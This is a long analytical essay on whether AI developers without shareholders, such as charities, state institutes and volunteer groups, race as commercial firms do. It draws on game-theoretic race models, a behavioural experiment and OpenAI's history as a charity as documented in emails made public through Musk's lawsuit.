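# Whether nonprofit, state-run and open-source AI developers race as profit-driven firms do

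## What is an AI race, and what does each explanation predict?

An AI race is a contest in which developers of artificial intelligence each try to build or release more capable systems before the others. The best-known contestants are frontier developers, organisations whose models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the mental work humans can do. Governments take part as funders, customers and planners. Charities, universities and groups of volunteers also build models, with far less money.

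AI races cause concern because, as the essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* explains, a contestant becomes willing to skimp on safety measures to improve its odds of winning. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had warned that slow regulation leaves the private sector locked in a race. His warning leaves open whether competition or private ownership matters more. Some writers hold that competition traps developers whatever their goals. Others hold that the pursuit of profit drives developers, who would race less without it. To tell these explanations apart, we need to look at developers without shareholders.

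Racing here means working faster, or with less care, than a developer would choose if it had no close rivals, because a rival might get there first. Speed and ambition alone do not qualify. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom, described the mission of his start-up Keen as "AGI or bust, by way of Mad Science!" This mission is ambitious, but it does not depend on a competitor. A small laboratory that releases one model a year may well be racing if it would have taken two years per model without close rivals.

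### Five signs of racing

Nobody can observe the world without rivals, so the evidence has to be indirect. Five signs serve for every case:

- Release timing: the developer brings a launch forward, or picks its date, in answer to a rival's launch.
- Spending or hiring: it sets its computing budget or its pay offers by what rivals spend and pay.
- Safety steps: it shortens, skips or overrules tests and reviews that it would otherwise carry out.
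- Refusal to pause: it carries on despite dangers it acknowledges, on the ground that others would not stop.
- Stated reasons: its leaders, founding documents or internal messages name a rival as the reason for haste.

Google's release of its chatbot Bard in 2023 shows the signs of racing in an ordinary commercial firm. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin, recounts that Google was alarmed by OpenAI's advance, declared a "code red", adjusted how much risk it would accept and rushed Bard out despite opposition from staff. Employees had called the system "a pathological liar" in internal discussions. Most cases offer less evidence than this one, which combines a rival's product, a hurried release and an overruled objection. A large computing budget could reflect a rival's budget or a belief that larger models work better, and a missing safety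 test could reflect haste, a lack of money or a belief that the model is harmless. A change in behaviour soon after a rival's move is better evidence of racing than high spending or limited testing.

A developer's refusal to pause is hard to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. A developer in that position could sincerely ask for a joint pause and still decline to stop alone, but one that only wanted to look responsible could make the same request, knowing that a joint pause was unlikely.

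Stated reasons are the easiest evidence for developers to produce, so they should be treated with caution. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require. Rivalry can also be a convenient excuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in 2023 that slowing down carried the risk that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", a reason for haste that would also suit a company with products to sell. Charities and state institutes also have audiences to please, so their stated reasons deserve the same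 caution.

### The multipolar-trap account

The view that competition itself is to blame gets much of its vocabulary from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander took the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and used it for what game theorists would call a bad equilibrium. In a multipolar trap, each competitor gives up something they all value because any that kept it would lose.

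In this trap, competitors pursuing the same goal get a chance to do better at it by sacrificing another value, such as safety or leisure. Those who do so gain an advantage, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but the value is gone and no single competitor can restore it.

Capitalism is only one of Alexander's fourteen examples. A garment manufacturer who would like to pay better wages cannot, because cheaper rivals would take the business. Countries would all be richer without armies, but they keep paying for them because a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion. Competition constrains both, though only the manufacturer is after profit. Alexander conceded that capitalism is a big part of what Moloch stands for, but thought that reading Moloch as capitalism alone "doesn't quite fit".

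Alexander listed four restraints that can keep competitors from sacrificing everything: surplus resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers or voters, and coordination, by which he meant agreements with some means of enforcing them. Surplus resources matter most for a developer without shareholders. A laboratory with a secure income and no fear of irrelevance can move slowly. The pressure to race grows only when falling behind would mean losing something the laboratory cannot do without, and real competition is often less severe than the word "trap" suggests.

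The physicist Max Tegmark and the science communicator Liv Boeree applied the idea to AI for a wide audience. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Tegmark said that Moloch was tricking developers into racing toward a goal that offered an enormous reward but also guaranteed humanity's destruction. Boeree uses "Moloch" and "multipolar trap" interchangeably, and in her TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, she blamed the trap rather than individual executives or companies. She also said that competition can be healthy, as when car makers compete to build safer cars, and hoped that AI companies could compete over safety in the same way.

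A researcher in game theory and AI alignment, commenting under Boeree's post, doubted one part of the talk, its appeal to leaders willing to refuse to play the game. The commenter argued that willingness might change nothing, because a leader who refused could lose the job. How much freedom leaders have to hold back, and what they lose by doing so, matter more. Both can be investigated, since a charity's director and a listed company's chief executive answer to different people.

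### The anti-capitalist account

The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) asked in a blog post why people who fear catastrophe from AGI will not discuss capitalism, and took the Tegmark interview as his example. He complained that Tegmark explained competition between capitalist firms with a figure from folklore when political economy, or even ordinary economics, would have served. In places Tegmark used Moloch as little more than a synonym for capitalist competition. Elsewhere, on Carrigan's reading, he used the word mystically and explained away the motives of the people doing the damage. The complaint fits Tegmark better than Alexander, who discussed capitalism by name and thought Marx had understood the mechanism very well. Still, Carrigan identified a real problem with the metaphor, which is that treating everyone as a victim of Moloch lets people avoid asking who owns the companies or who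 collects the gains.

Lovely gave more detail than Carrigan's short post. He argued that profit-seeking firms, like polluters, push risks onto people who never agreed to bear them. One Google researcher told him that large companies rushing for market share see safety as "a kind of silly distraction". His most useful evidence is that the three leading laboratories of the time, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not begin as profit-seekers but as independent bodies with a mission. By early 2024 Google owned DeepMind outright, Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon, and Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A developer at one leading laboratory said that the leaders want profit mainly as a means of raising funds, but that the investors then press for profit in earnest.

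That testimony comes from one anonymous person, but it points to an important distinction. The shareholder profit motive is pressure to earn returns for owners. It differs from the need for money to pay for computing and staff, which charities also have.

A reader of Lovely's article soon raised the obvious counterexample, the Soviet Union. It was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. It was not visibly more careful, either. The reader cited the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 1979 escape of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The reader added that state priorities drive much of China's AI industry.

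Lovely replied that he had described the present landscape and made few claims about how another economic system would behave. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI, but Lovely saw a difference of degree. He argued that a firm can raise its profits dramatically by automating labour, whereas a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, and is more likely to make sacrifices to reduce a risk to everyone. Another participant, who was more sympathetic to capitalism, similarly argued that owners buy vast amounts of computing hardware because they expect to collect the returns, while officials have weaker personal reasons to do so. The first reader accepted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but thought the difference too small to make the economic system the main issue.

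The Soviet example is strong evidence against the idea that only capitalists pursue dangerous technology, but weaker evidence about AI laboratories. The Soviet state faced a nuclear-armed enemy, which a charity does not, and the Chernobyl disaster shows carelessness but not that a rival's progress caused that carelessness.

### Three claims about profit

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three claims.

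The boldest claim is that profit is necessary for racing, so developers without a shareholder profit motive would not race at all. One well-documented case of such a developer racing would refute it. Few writers defend this claim explicitly, though the slogan that AI risk is really a problem of capitalism can suggest it.

A more modest claim is that profit makes racing worse, as Lovely puts it in the section heading "Capitalism Makes It Worse". A single charity that races would not disprove this. Testing it requires comparing how much commercial and non-commercial developers race when their rivals are about equally close, and such pairs of developers are hard to find.

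It is also possible that profit is one prize among several. Lovely wrote that developers would press on for riches "or simply the glory" of creating superintelligence, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has called that prospect the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. National power is another prize, as is the chance to decide how the technology will behave. On this view a developer races when being first brings something that coming second does not. Taking away shareholders removes one such reward and may leave the others in place. (Formal race models usually put a single value on winning, whatever the prize consists of.)

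The multipolar-trap account is compatible with profit making races worse and with profit being one prize among several. It conflicts only with the claim that profit is necessary for a race, and Lovely's careful version of the anti-capitalist account does not need that claim. The two accounts therefore disagree mainly about how much racing would remain without shareholders.

### Developers without ordinary shareholders

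The organisations that can help to answer this differ in who may take money out and in whom they depend on.

| Kind of developer | Who may take profits out | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nobody; any surplus must serve the charity's purpose | Donations and grants | OpenAI, 2015 to 2019 |
| Capped-profit company | Investors, up to a fixed multiple of what they put in | Investors who accept the cap, and customers | OpenAI's for-profit arm as set up in 2019 |
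| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders, though directors must also weigh a stated public purpose | Investors and customers | Anthropic |
| Founder-funded laboratory | The owner, who may choose to take nothing | The owner's fortune or other business | DeepSeek |
| State institute | Nobody, or the state | Public budgets and official favour | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Volunteer group | Nobody | Unpaid time and donated computing | EleutherAI in its early years |

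Charities, state institutes and volunteer groups are the clearest cases, because no private owner expects a return. Capped-profit companies and public benefit corporations are mixed. OpenAI pledged that returns above 100 times an investment would go to its nonprofit, but investors could still hope for an enormous gain below that cap. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an interview with the radio programme This Is Hell!, Lovely objected that no mechanism ensured that the nonprofit would share the money with the world. A founder-funded laboratory is legally a private business, and it is free from profit pressure only while its owner is patient and has the money to fund it.

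### What each account predicts

The multipolar-trap explanation predicts that a developer without shareholders will show the same signs of racing as a commercial firm whose rivals are equally close. These signs should grow stronger as a rival approaches and fade when the developer has a long lead or has stopped competing. A nonprofit that holds back should lose staff, funding or influence, and may change its legal form to keep competing. Its leaders should favour a binding joint pause but refuse to pause alone. Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who held a strong version of this view and did not think that intentions particularly mattered under such intense competitive pressure.

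The anti-capitalist account predicts fewer and weaker signs of racing where no owner expects a return. A charity should find it easier than a company to delay a release, publish an unwelcome safety result or stop work without waiting for others to do so. Racing should begin, or clearly worsen, when investors arrive, and ease if those investors lose influence. An institute with a guaranteed public budget should race less than a start-up that must raise its next funding round.

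If instead profit is one prize among several, a developer's legal form should matter less than what its leaders hope to win. A state institute whose ministry wants national leadership could race hard, while a volunteer group with no hope of reaching the frontier might not race at all. The volunteer group's slow pace would then be little evidence that profit drives racing, because the group would lack both shareholders and a prize within reach.

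The best test of whether investors cause racing is whether it starts before they invest, because they cannot have caused it if it does. If a developer races harder after investors arrive, it is harder to tell why, since its rivals may have become stronger over the same period, as OpenAI's did after 2019.

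## Does the theory of races need a profit motive?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race mathematically, and later researchers still cite it. The competitors are "teams", which could be companies, ministries or charities, and none of the equations include money.

### A race without money

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

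In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues once describe the winning project as "successful and profitable", but profit has no other role, and no team in the model pays for computing, sells anything or answers to an owner.

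The danger is easiest to work out for two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability ∆ (delta), and suppose that the leader has chosen safety level s. The second team has two options:

- It can undercut the leader. To win, it must make up the whole gap by cutting precautions, so its safety level has to fall just below s − ∆. Its victory is then safe with a probability of about s − ∆, and that is what undercutting is worth.
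- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

The second team gains by undercutting the leader if s − ∆ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than ∆/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, so it chooses a safety level of ∆/e, or 1 if ∆/e is more than 1.

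| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1 | None | 75% |

Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.2 removes the danger if the leader is ahead by 0.2, but leaves a 75% chance of disaster if the lead is only 0.05. If the teams are level, any enmity above zero reduces the leader's safety to zero. A reform that reduced enmity without eliminating it would therefore help most when one team was clearly ahead, and least in a close race.

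Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, which is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This result complicates the case for openness, a subject Bostrom later returned to.

### What profit does to enmity

Any reward that only the winner receives will create "enmity", even if the teams don't hate each other. When payoffs are not scaled from 0 to 1, enmity is what a team loses when a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. Profit can change either loss.

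Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each value their own safe victory at 100, the other's at 50 and a disaster at 0. Their enmity is 50/100, or 0.5, so a lead of 0.2 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If 40 of the 100 is profit that only the winner can earn, then without it each company would value its own victory at 60 and the other's still at 50. Enmity would fall to 10/60, or about 0.17, and the same lead would be large enough for complete safety, as we would expect from the anti-capitalist account.

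The result is different if the runner-up makes money too. Suppose profit accounts for 30 of the value each company places on either safe outcome, because safe AI would bring both companies customers. Without that profit, each would value its own victory at 70 and the other's at 20. The gap between first and second place would still be 50, but each company would have less to lose in a disaster, so enmity would rise to about 0.71 and the chance of disaster to 72%. In this model, profit encourages racing only to the extent that the winner gets more of it than the loser.

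Enmity can also be high where there is no profit. The leaders of a charity might believe that a rival would use even a safe AI to seize power. If they valued their own victory at 100 and the rival's at 20, their enmity would be 0.8, and two such charities with a lead of 0.2 between them would face a 75% chance of disaster. (Fear that the rival is careless does not count as enmity, because the safety level already accounts for the risk of an accident.) Scientists who want to publish first have a similar but milder reason for enmity. For states, which have no shareholders, the reason may be power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries and gives a safe winner a payoff of 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. In this model, W plays the same role as enmity.

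Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but real races mix charities with companies. In the derivation above, only the second team's enmity limits the leader's safety. A charity with no enmity would still have to cut its precautions to stay ahead of a company that badly wanted to win. If the charity's lead were 0.2 and the company's enmity were 1, the charity's safety level would be 0.2.

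The charity could cut the chance of disaster from 80% to about 20% by publicly binding itself to complete safety, because the company could then win with a safety level just under 0.8. A charity that cared only about a safe outcome would prefer this, but a company with an enmity of 1 in the same position would rather race. In this model, a nonprofit's good intentions therefore matter mainly if it is willing to lose.

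### Profit as a prize and as a reason for care

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treated profit as the prize for which AI developers compete. They compared AI development to a patent race, in which the first firm receives the largest reward. That firm may be able to keep its methods secret, win customers who find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and staff. Testing takes time and money, so a careful firm risks falling behind, which can create a multipolar trap.

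Askell and colleagues questioned how much firms gain by coming first. Latecomers can copy a pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better than the pioneer. The race may also have no finishing line, in which case firms compete to stay ahead. If coming first brings little advantage, firms have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, however much they want profit.

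The desire for profit can also make firms more careful. Customers pay more for products they trust, accidents damage a firm's reputation, courts award compensation and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from launching early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that these pressures make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

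A fine can make care more profitable than carelessness without changing companies' desire for profit. Suppose that two companies earn 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each company then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. With a fine of 2 for carelessness, a company facing a careful rival earns 3 if it is careful and 2 if it is careless. Against a careless rival, it breaks even if it is careful and loses 1 if it is careless.

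Askell and colleagues expected companies to have weaker incentives to make AI safe than to make drugs or cars safe. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, many of the harms fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

Even so, they treated a company that cares only about profit as a "worst case", reasoning that other motives will rarely push against responsible development. This seems too optimistic. A team that fears what its rivals would do with AI has a non-commercial motive for cutting corners. Taking away profit can also weaken the restraints that depend on it. A volunteer group has few assets for a court to seize, and a state institute may have little to fear from a regulator if the same ministers direct both.

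In October, Tsoy (2026) went further in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and described conditions in which competition raises spending on safety. Tsoy models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An agency's reputation may suffer if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, so the agency spends money on safety training to prevent such accidents. Having fewer accidents lowers its costs, which lets it take business from the others.

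That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, because the other agencies have lost it. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, if five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry.

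The level of safety spending that maximises industry profit is a low standard, because it leaves out harm to the public. Tsoy also found that the provider of the language model may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit, and that stronger competition can reduce total safety spending by shrinking the firms' profits. More importantly, the model excludes catastrophes, and no firm in it gains by launching first, so it describes competition without a race. If commercial developers tested more thoroughly than volunteers for offensive or unreliable answers, Tsoy's model could explain why, but we would learn little about which group would race towards AGI.

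### When profit-seeking firms hold back

A catastrophe would end a company's profits, and that risk may be enough to slow the company down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

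If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm could gain by changing course alone, and the firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. In between, both racing and restraint are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh noted that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted harm to society. A charity might have an advantage over a company in this respect. Fudenberg and Koh also thought their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

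*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler mathematics. Each side chooses between building a superintelligent AI and pausing. If the probability of disaster is low, building is better whatever the other side does. Above a threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D the harm of a disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Halving the value of winning would lower it to about 5%, so taking profit out of the prize could make a joint pause easier to sustain, as could taking out national power or glory.

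Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two causes of haste. Laboratories compete for a commercial prize that an early arrival is more likely to win, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

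Gan then awarded the prize by lottery, so that arriving early no longer improved a laboratory's chances. The laboratories still wanted the prize, had businesses to protect and ignored most of the danger to others, but they slowed to 55 months and the risk fell to 12%. In this scenario, self-interested laboratories are dangerous mainly because speed helps them beat one another. The equations would be the same if the prize were something other than money.

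The figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so much of the result follows from that choice. Removing the contest closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if done first, but only about 39% if the laboratories already count all the danger they create. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap.

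In the model that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn present in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. A nonprofit developer could reason the same way.

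The models also differ over whether founding a careful developer helps. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues in which nobody knows anyone's capability, adding a third team to a race between two can raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% (with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances, partly because private competitors respond by becoming more careful. The results differ largely because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the newcomer would want to win as much as everyone else, while the public project puts safety before speed. A charity or state institute could be either kind of newcomer.

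### An experiment with a cash prize

People may not behave as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with a small online race, reported in July in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

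Participants received a fixed £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5 from the race and a separate gambling task. The winner of the race received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units and the player who chose Safe earned 0.6.

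A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would earn £1.18 each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about £1.22 each in the 10% group, but 14p each in the 90% group.

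Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A participant's general willingness to gamble did not predict Unsafe choices either.

Their main findings come from analyses they had not planned in advance. The clearest is that people tended to copy their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

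The multipolar-trap account predicts that people will match a rival's risky choice, but the experiment cannot show that they would do so without a financial reward. Every group had both a rival and a cash prize. Unsafe also paid more than Safe within each round, whatever the opponent did, so some participants may have chosen it for the extra pennies rather than to keep up with their rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the same game, kept the 100-unit prize. Separating the two explanations would require one group that raced for no money and another that could earn the same money without a rival.

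## Did OpenAI race while it was a charity?

OpenAI was a charity, with no owners or investors, from December 2015 until March 2019. Shareholders therefore could not have caused any racing it did in those years, although its founders may have hoped to become shareholders later.

Much of the evidence comes from emails and private notes that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its largest donor. The emails and notes are better evidence of motive than press statements because their writers did not expect strangers to read them. But Musk's colleagues wanted his money, so they had a reason to play up the threat from Google when they wrote to him. Both sides also chose which documents to publicise.

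### Getting there before Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. He suggested that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and whose researchers would earn "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email.

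The plan for OpenAI therefore included the usual argument against pausing, that others would carry on anyway, before the organization had a name. The email does not show that Altman meant to cut corners on safety. In June he told Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

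Rivals' spending also influenced how much money OpenAI said it had. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk worried that this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not give. The charity eventually raised roughly $135 million, about a third of it from Musk.

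On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", according to an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked the team to promise to ignore other offers.

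OpenAI, then a charity, set its pay according to what it expected a rival to do. This is fairly weak evidence of racing, because hospitals and universities also raise pay to keep staff, and well-paid researchers are not necessarily less careful. OpenAI also relied on people who would accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Facebook, for example, had verbally offered one team member about $1.25 million a year.

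In emails from February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to hire the best people, whatever it took, and to work with great urgency. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

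The founders feared an accident, and also feared what DeepMind would do with a working AGI. The second fear is the kind of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues include in their model.

### Why keeping up took so much money

At first Sutskever did not think computing was the main obstacle. He told Musk in February 2016 that the field lacked key ideas, that talented people produced those ideas, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI (2024) published the messages in which he explained why to Musk and Brockman. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

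1. To be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year.
2. Breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers find it hard to keep track of longer experiments, so the speed of their hardware limits the size of model they can try.
3. Until recently, Google's extra chips had only let it run more experiments than a university could. New methods let hundreds of chips work on one experiment, so Google could now run bigger ones. The smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had grown by 10 to 100 times.
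4. OpenAI had 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year.
5. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially every year, though he believed that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

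All the donations that OpenAI received as a charity would have covered less than 2% of that last figure.

If Sutskever was right about computing, a laboratory with no rivals would also have needed a great deal of it, so not all of this is racing. The timetable is clearer evidence of rivalry. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. A developer with no close rivals could have waited for the faster chips and probably run the same experiments for much less money. Sutskever instead wanted eight times as many chips immediately and an "overwhelming hardware advantage" after that.

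### The quarrel over a for-profit company

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested that it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit developer of AI and hardware in 2018 and, later, a government project. He and Musk were using competition from the Chinese state as an argument for setting up a company.

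OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would control the proposed for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, be chief executive and control the board, though he wrote that this control would "change quickly" as the board grew. In September he had a public benefit corporation registered for this purpose. Brockman and Sutskever rejected his terms five days later, saying they could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

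The deal therefore failed over control, and no one in these exchanges suggested that OpenAI stop trying to keep up with Google. The founders went back to looking for donations. Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, disliked the move towards profit. According to a message that Transformer quotes, he had hinted at a larger gift if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything.

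OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which suggest that OpenAI was not desperate for capital at the time. Brockman wrote that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The difficulty was raising the $10 billion that he and Sutskever expected to need later. Musk told them that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that number.

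Musk instead proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, agreed that OpenAI's funding could not reach Google's scale. He feared that outside investors might push it in the wrong directions and hoped that profits from self-driving cars could pay for the research instead. OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla. When Musk had earlier wanted to buy a chip company through Tesla, Brockman and Sutskever had objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission.

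Musk left the board in February 2018. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had joined OpenAI a few months earlier, testified about Musk's farewell meeting in May 2026, as reported by Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. Achiam said Musk told the 50 or 60 employees present that Tesla was going to speed up its own AI work and might hire engineers whom OpenAI also wanted. According to Achiam, Musk also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster.

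Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to AGI. Achiam told him such a race was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy with the message that he should never stop being "a jackass for safety".

Achiam was recalling a meeting from eight years earlier, as a witness for a company in which he held more than $10 million in equity. OpenAI's own account of the meeting puts less emphasis on speed and says Musk explained that only Tesla could raise enough money. Even if Achiam's memory is accurate, he and his colleagues were objecting to a new race between Musk and everyone else. OpenAI did not slow down, and they were not asking it to.

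### The capped-profit company

Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind without "billions per year immediately". Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. OpenAI could therefore have survived for some time as a charity, but its leaders turned to investors because they wanted to work on a scale they did not think donors would pay for.

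In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company that the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff and had decided to grow much faster than planned. The company capped returns for both investors and employees. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, twice the figure Altman had been considering a year earlier. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion before reaching the cap.

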